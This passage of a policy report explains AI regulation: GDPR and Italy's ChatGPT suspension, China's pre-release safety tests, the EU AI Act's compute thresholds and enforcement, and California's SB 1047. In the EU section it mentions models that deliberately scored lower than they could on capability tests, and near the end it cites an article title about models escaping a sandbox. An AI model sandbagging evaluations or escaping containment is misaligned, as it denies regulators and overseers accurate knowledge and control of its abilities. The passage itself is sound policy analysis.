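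Newer models still memorise training text. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered about 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Developers have since replaced these models, and a famous novel is an easy case because copies are all over the internet. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a current model would reveal a private person's address. It does show that safeguards can hide a great deal of memorised text without removing it from the model.

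OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources. It avoided websites with large amounts of personal data but said it could not exclude such data altogether, because models need it to learn how language works. It also trained its models to refuse requests for private information. The refusals stop casual users from getting this information, but anyone who gets around them may still be able to obtain it.

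### Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, addressed these problems in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024. Ireland's authority had asked for it so that regulators would apply the GDPR to AI models consistently. Such opinions are guidance, but they can carry great weight in court. The judge in Rome relied on one from 2019 when she annulled the fine.

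The Board first considered whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous, in which case the GDPR would not apply to the model. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The Board disagreed that this holds for every model, and considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. The extraction studies make it hard for a developer to claim anonymity without thorough tests of its own.

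The Board also accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interest to train a model, if it passes a three-part test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. Building a chatbot to help users can qualify.
2. The developer must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it.
3. People's rights and interests must not outweigh the developer's interest.

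The last part depends partly on whether people could reasonably have expected this use of their data. Someone who posted on a hobby forum in 2009 may never have imagined it, even though the post was public. A developer can improve its case by removing identifying details or giving people an easy way to object before training begins.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the developer's later use of it may also be unlawful. Another company that adopts the model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, although the authority can still punish the earlier training. Authorities can impose fines, restrict the use of data, or order the company to erase the dataset or even the model, as the FTC did with Everalbum's facial-recognition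 models.

This approach gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make the GDPR more permissive. They would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, while giving people an unconditional right to object. Developers could also keep some leftover sensitive data, such as health information, if removing it would take disproportionate effort and they stopped it from appearing in outputs. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

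### What the suspension cost

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the suspension as a natural experiment. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), drew attention for reporting that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these users published a release on a typical day, and the suspension reduced this share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

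A larger study has replaced that version. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It measured the change between the four working days before the suspension and the four after it, and compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain. About 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub on a given day. The suspension raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and a fall of more than about one point is unlikely.

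The results differed by experience. Users with newer accounts were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the suspension, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users closed slightly fewer reported bugs and other issues. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time on ChatGPT's faulty code, though they admit that ChatGPT may just have been distracting them.

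Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the suspension, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Beginners lost the most productivity, although they had done better without ChatGPT in the shorter study. A few days may be too short to see the effect on a software project, but over four months other differences between the countries could distort the comparison more. Both studies cover only public work on GitHub, so they do not measure what students, translators or small businesses lost.

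Many people also looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries chosen to resemble it before the suspension. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. Anyone who got around the block kept sending personal data to OpenAI, so it protected them less than the Garante intended, and getting around it took them time.

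### What the suspension achieved

The suspension made OpenAI act quickly. Within a month the company had published clearer information, given people ways to object to the use of their data, and started asking users about their age. It offered the objection and deletion forms to users across Europe. Some of this might have happened anyway, since OpenAI had already drafted a data-protection assessment in February and changed its privacy policy in March. The Garante could have set the same deadlines without a suspension, but OpenAI would have had less reason to hurry.

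The order interrupted OpenAI's collection of new conversations from Italy but did not change the models OpenAI had already trained. It was still a reasonable temporary measure, because the Garante could reverse it and used the time to obtain information and concrete changes. It did less to settle the law, since three years later no court had decided whether OpenAI's original training was lawful.

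Regulators can use privacy law to address some of a model's wider effects. The Garante used the GDPR's data protection rules to act on its concern that ChatGPT would give children answers unsuited to their age, a harm that comes from the model's output. The Garante can also demand a company's internal documents, including its risk assessment, before anyone has proved an injury. In early 2025 it restricted the use of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026).

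However, the GDPR applies only where personal data is involved. Its accuracy rule applies if ChatGPT invents a criminal record for a named person, but not if it gives dangerously wrong advice about a medicine, because that false statement is about a drug. Risks from a model's capabilities have even less connection to personal data. The developer of a dangerous model could meet every condition the Garante set and publish the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. If a privacy regulator tried to stop such a model over a missing notice, it would have to let the model return once the company had published the notice.

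## China's checks on training data and models before release

In China, most companies must assess a chatbot's training data and answers before offering it to the public. Italy's Garante, by contrast, acted four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the personal data was already in the model. China's requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued in July 2023, just over seven months after ChatGPT's release.

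### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, AGORA's English translation) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank can therefore build a model for its own staff, and a laboratory can train a very powerful model and run it internally, without filing anything under the Measures.

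Every provider that offers generative AI to the public must use lawfully sourced training data, respect copyright and have people's consent or another legal ground for using their personal information. Providers must also prevent discrimination and uphold the "Core Socialist Values", which rules out content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image.

The duty to file before launch applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, and officials could apply it to almost any popular chatbot. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Officials can inspect the service and require the company to explain where its training data came from. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct a violation, and they can have foreign services blocked for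 breaking the rules.

*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest notice on the register from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), describes two ways to comply. Generative AI services complete a national filing with the CAC. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed registers with the local internet regulator instead. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

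### How a company tests its data and its model

The Measures do not specify how to carry out the security assessment. The details are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and other AI companies helped draft it.

The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, a category that includes terrorism and pornography as well as subversion. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The document calls these 29 "illegal and unhealthy information". The other two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

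| Check | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
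| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose a company wants to train a text chatbot on 50 million documents, including posts from an online forum. It samples 2,000 posts and finds prohibited content in 90 of them, or 4.5%, so it may collect from the forum. If it had found 110, or 5.5%, it would have had to exclude the forum.

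The company then filters all its documents and checks what remains. Its reviewers read 4,000 documents, and its software checks 5 million. To pass, no more than 160 of the documents read by reviewers and 100,000 of those checked by software can contain prohibited content. If the whole collection only just met the software limit, a million documents with prohibited content would remain in it.

After training the model, the company asks it 1,000 questions from its bank, and no more than 100 of the answers may be unacceptable. Under the 2024 document, the company does this three times, judging the answers once each with human reviewers, a list of keywords and a classification model. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history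 and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore has to train its chatbot to give political answers that officials will accept, because a chatbot that declined to discuss politics would fail the test.

A sample of 1,000 questions measures the overall pass rate fairly well. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching the required 90%. But there is no separate pass rate for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern the promotion of terrorism, about 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000, and the model could fail all 25 and still pass. The refusal test has the same weakness. Its bank of 500 questions needs to include only 20 on each risk, so about 12 of those would appear among the 300 sampled. The model could wrongly answer all 12 and still pass, because it is allowed 15 wrong answers.

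The company can write the questions and run the tests itself, or hire an outside assessor. Senior managers, including the company's legal representative, have to sign the report, so they cannot easily blame a junior engineer if it is false.

### The national standard that followed

In April 2025 Chinese authorities turned the document into a national standard, which took effect that November. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) keeps the same percentages. The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers are in the main text, while the other rates are in an appendix "for reference". Companies now have to sample text, images, audio and video separately. They must also look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and meet new requirements for models that run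 on a user's device.

In the 2024 document, the authorities told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. They set no test for any of these risks, and they left the passage out of the 2025 standard.

The Interim Measures are binding, but the standard is classed as "recommended" in its catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025). A company that wants to file would still find the standard hard to ignore. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the 2024 document set a clear standard for the security assessment that the Measures require. That document let companies use other methods if they could prove these were equally safe. CSET, the American research centre that translated both texts, doubts that the authorities can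 enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### From content to capability

Officials returned to the long-term risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, released it in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025) analyse its list of nearly 30 risks in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. Some of the risks resemble fears that Americans report in polls, such as falling demand for labour, weaker independent learning and emotional dependence on AI.

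Framework 2.0 also warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends excluding sensitive data on these subjects from training. It warns too that criminals could turn open-weight models into malicious ones. To address loss of control, it recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

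Companies do not have to follow this guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version of the framework, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. The framework grades a system by its level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it.

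China soon adopted binding rules that address emotional dependence on AI. In April 2026, less than seven months after Framework 2.0 appeared, the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on human-like AI services. The rules took effect on 15 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the rules, defines such services as those that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. This definition covers an AI companion that chats with a lonely user every evening, but not a chatbot that only answers questions about train times.

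Companies must assess the safety of such a service before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also give users an easy way to leave, and GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that they must not share conversation records with third parties.

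The user thresholds are the kind of trigger Xavier recommends, and a company can count its users much more easily than it can measure a model's dangerous abilities. They suit a harm that may build up gradually as more people rely on a service, but they would be a poor trigger for weapons risks, where a single user could be enough to cause harm.

### Numbers, delays and compliance

By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services nationally and registered 955 apps or functions locally. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 national filings and 435 local registrations. Companies therefore completed 497 national filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

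ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out that these figures do not show how many models or AI companies China has. The CAC's notice also omits how many applications officials rejected and how many companies gave up, so the register cannot show how strict the checks are.

The best evidence on how long filing takes comes from Beijing, which accounts for about 30% of China's filed models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). In February 2026, city officials said they had cut the average filing time from four months to two by guiding companies individually, as GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports. The officials were promoting their own work, and companies elsewhere may have waited longer. Even with a two-month wait, generative AI has grown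 rapidly in China, reaching more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026.

There is less evidence on cost. For a text-only service, reviewers following the appendix to the 2025 standard check at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 questions for the refusal tests. If each check took a minute, the work would take about 93 hours, a trivial expense for a large developer. Filtering all the data, writing the questions and updating them every month probably cost much more, and these costs would burden small companies most.

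Compliance after launch is far from complete. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information. The number of products is more than seven times the number of services and apps on the register at the end of August. The campaign total does not show how many of these products should have filed, and some may have broken rules unrelated to filing, but it suggests that many AI products either avoid the checks or break the rules after passing them.

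### What officials learn from the checks

Under the filing system, Chinese officials receive an assessment before the public can use a service, and they can demand an account of its training data. This lets them act before anyone is harmed, whereas the FTC usually acts afterwards. The system also requires companies to filter data before training, which is much easier than removing memorised material later.

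Chinese officials can revise the technical details quickly too. They replaced the 2024 document within 14 months without changing the Interim Measures, which is close to what Reuel and Undheim mean by adaptive governance. But quick revision can weaken protection, as when the new version dropped the passage on long-term risks. The public has little power to object to such changes, and companies helped draft both versions.

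The main objection is that the checks largely serve political control. Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The academics Zou and Zhang also say the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. A high pass rate partly reflects censorship, since a chatbot could pass by repeating the official account of a politically forbidden event and count as unsafe for describing it accurately.

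A government that rejects censorship could use the same sampling method with a different list of prohibited content, such as images of child sexual abuse or instructions for making weapons. It would need much stricter limits, because a source in which 4% of the images showed child sexual abuse would be unacceptable in any country, and a few documents on a dangerous virus might matter more than many offensive forum posts.

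Officials also learn little about dangerous capabilities from the checks. When a chatbot refuses a question about explosives, its developer learns that the safeguard worked that time, but not how much the model knows or what it could do as an agent. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as those the British government runs, are meant to measure this knowledge and ability directly. The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, self-replication or help with biological weapons as separate items, and a model could improve greatly at all of these without its score changing. The delay before release therefore has little option value for these risks, because officials learn mainly how the chatbot handles prohibited content.

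The exemption for internal use leaves another gap. A developer could lose control of an agent while testing it, long before offering it to the public. The exemption makes sense for a university experiment or a bank's internal chatbot, but a laboratory's most capable models may be most dangerous during internal testing. It is also unclear whether the filing duty covers a developer that only publishes a model's weights, because the standard defines providers as those that offer a service through an interface.

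China could fill some of these gaps without building a new system. TC260 wrote the 2025 standard before Framework 2.0, and a revision could add tests for the weapons and loss-of-control risks listed in the framework. Officials already have the filing procedure and the power to inspect. They would also need reliable tests, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

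## The European Union's duties for models above a compute threshold

The European Union bases extra duties on how much computation went into training a model, whereas China's filing duty depends on whether the public can use a service. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the developer of any general-purpose model must document it. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as one multiplication, the developer must normally also test the model for severe risks and limit those risks.

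### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers who want to regulate the most dangerous models before release can use training compute as an early, rough sign of which ones deserve attention. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, and developers plan how much they will use months ahead because they have to buy or rent the chips. They can test what a model does only once it exists, and its effects on society become visible even later.

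For most language models, developers can estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters.

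Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

Officials can check such an estimate against the hardware. If a developer has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the developer would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost about $14 million, so most small companies would stay below the threshold, but some start-ups would not.

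The United States used a compute threshold first. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. Companies did not need permission to release a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California later used the 10^26 figure in its disclosure law.

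### Duties for every general-purpose model

The EU's lower tier covers far more models. The Commission, the EU's executive, treats 10^23 FLOP as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose, a hundredth of the upper threshold. The German article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that a specialised system, for example one that only forecasts the weather, does not count even if it used that much. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text of that part of the Act, lists what the developer must do:

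- Keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their products.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data.
- Publish a summary of the content it used for training.

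Developers that publish a model's weights and other details under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the upper tier.

The Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, from Malta's data-protection authority, explains that developers must list their main collections of data and describe their other sources. For text taken from the internet, most developers must name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. A newspaper may therefore learn that a developer copied its website, but the summary does not show a private person whether the model memorised their address, a problem that Italy's Garante raised under the GDPR. The summary also does not measure what the model can do.

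These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

### Duties above 10^25 FLOP

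The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". The AI Act uses this term for risks from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market or spread widely through products built on those models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

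artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of the text, sets out four further duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

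The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore still face the extra duties. The Commission's criteria include test results, the kinds of input and output a model handles, and how many businesses and individuals use it.

Suppose a company calculates that training its translation model will use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold. The company can attach evidence that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. A developer whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months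 if it has new reasons.

The evidence must concern the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The translation company might show that its model fails at hacking and biology tasks. But a developer that wants an exemption has little reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, and in experiments some models have deliberately scored lower than they could. Low scores should count only if outside testers have seriously tried to bring out those abilities.

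The rules are less clear for models that a company keeps to itself. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the duty to notify can begin during training, and developers in the upper tier must assess risks from development as well as use. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also counts a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for a process that is essential to a product for others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that uses a model only to speed up its own research outside Europe could probably still avoid most of the duties until it releases the model. The EU's rules therefore still have a gap for internal use, though a smaller one than China's.

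### The Code of Practice

The Act requires adversarial testing but does not specify how much is enough. Independent experts filled in such details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

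A company that signs the Code's third chapter agrees to write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and describes what the company will do if a model approaches the next level. Before release, the company evaluates the model, often with independent testers, and sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The Code also gives the company two days to file a first report on a serious incident if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days if someone dies.

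These are if-then commitments, but the law behind them gives the AI Office more leverage than a purely voluntary promise would. Their main weakness is that each company chooses its own limits. If two developers found the same ability in their models, one might delay release while the other declared the risk acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, though it relies heavily on the company's own report.

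Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. Signatories can expect the Commission to take their commitments into account when setting a fine. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed any part of the Code by the end of July 2026, but it has the same legal duties as the other companies.

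### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year after the duties began, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Its AI Office received information from developers and discussed their safety practices in "technical compliance dialogues". According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office still prefers to try these talks before using its formal powers.

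Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. If an evaluation raises serious, well-founded concern about a systemic risk, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to require safeguards. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer offers suitable safeguards during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

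The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must prove that the company acted intentionally or negligently and hear its side. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

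The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks.

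The European Commission's *Article 91* obliges developers of general-purpose models to supply the information requested in the letters, and the Commission can fine those that refuse or mislead it. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company might therefore think it could ignore them, as it can with simple requests about AI systems, the products built on models.

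More than 30 summaries were still missing a year after the duty began, which suggests that many companies did little until the Commission could punish them. Some of these companies may have offered only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027, so the figure may overstate how many broke the law. The news site Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the replies concerned safety and security, but according to Mondaq, the AI Office had asked the group of 30 about copyright and training data.

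As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) commented on draft rules of procedure, but those rules concern AI systems rather than models.

Some researchers and campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape the years that followed. She wanted officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. But a large fine could provoke the United States. When the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

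The requests for information were a sensible first step because they took few resources and gave the Commission evidence it would need for any stronger action. Its ability to use that evidence depends partly on staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people in the AI Office worked on AI safety before enforcement began. They can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Commission has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on a model. These companies can see faults that the developer has not reported, but they may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

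### Whether the threshold selects the right models

Compute can be a poor guide to capability. The table applies the formula to two models released in 2024, using their developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% |
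| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 33% |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a small fraction of them for any one token, so it needed less than a tenth of the computation that Meta's model did. In DeepSeek's own tests, it outperformed Meta's model on most benchmarks. On these estimates, the threshold covers Meta's model but not the stronger DeepSeek-V3, which would face the duties only if the Commission designated it. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting good results, but the difference in compute is so large that the example would count against the threshold even if DeepSeek-V3 were slightly weaker than Meta's model.

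Developers also keep finding ways to train models with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to 14 months. If the trend continued, an ability that required 10^25 FLOP when EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023 would have required about 4 × 10^23 three years later, well below the threshold. The ends of the interval give a range of about 7 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^24. These figures are extrapolations, and progress in predicting text may differ from progress in a dangerous skill such as hacking.

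The count also omits computation after release. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the 200-billion-parameter model would use about 4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first worked through a hard problem in 100,000 tokens, it would use about a hundred times as much. This might let it solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute would still be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

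The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute used for post-training and for generating synthetic training data. The 6ND formula leaves both out, so a developer that relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that its model was below the threshold. The guidelines normally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts the many businesses that make small changes, but someone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model with far less compute than that.

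Officials disagree about what to do with the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers rebut the classification. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). With about 40 safety staff, the AI Office could struggle to examine them all closely.

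The right threshold depends on its purpose. If the aim is to identify the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers use more compute. If the aim is to catch every model that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, it should fall, because developers will need less and less compute to build such a model. No single figure can serve both aims, and raising the threshold to help European companies would cause it to miss more of the dangerous models.

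Defenders of the threshold can reply that it only selects models for scrutiny. A developer can contest the result, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that proves dangerous. The Commission can also change the figure through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. This reply answers the objection that 10^25 is arbitrary well, since officials need a simple starting rule and can reverse a mistaken presumption. The reply is less convincing for models below the threshold, because their developers need not conduct the extra tests, so the Commission may not learn of a dangerous ability in time to designate them.

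The EU would reduce both kinds of error if it required only a short notification above a lower threshold and reserved the more demanding duties for models that show worrying abilities in tests. The AI Office would then learn about more models without examining them all in depth. It would still need reliable tests and have to process more notifications.

The Commission has been slow to use its power to amend the rules. In October 2025, its research arm published six studies on compute thresholds and other ways of classifying models, as MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025) reported. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that prioritized reviewing the threshold in 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. When the EU amended the Act in July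 2026, it left the threshold at 10^25.

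## California's disclosure law and the audits added in Illinois

California also uses training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate, but its law mainly requires them to disclose how they handle severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in 2025, a year after vetoing a more demanding bill. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Illinois will make the largest developers hire independent auditors every year from 2028.

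### The bill that Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to maintain a kill switch, undergo an outside audit every year, and determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. An April draft of the bill (California Legislature, *SB 1047*, 2024) also proposed a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would review developers' annual certification reports and publish summaries.

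Wiener wanted these safeguards in place before a catastrophe, while his opponents doubted the danger was real. Eight of California's members of Congress told Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. OpenAI's leaders also opposed the bill.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his argument that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In his veto message, he also wrote that the state should adopt safety protocols and proactive guardrails.

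Newsom's first reason has some merit, since DeepSeek-V3 outperformed a model trained with far more compute. But it supports widening the bill, and the law he later signed also covers only the largest models. His second reason reflects the evidence dilemma, and he responded by asking three academic leaders for a report.

### "Trust but verify"

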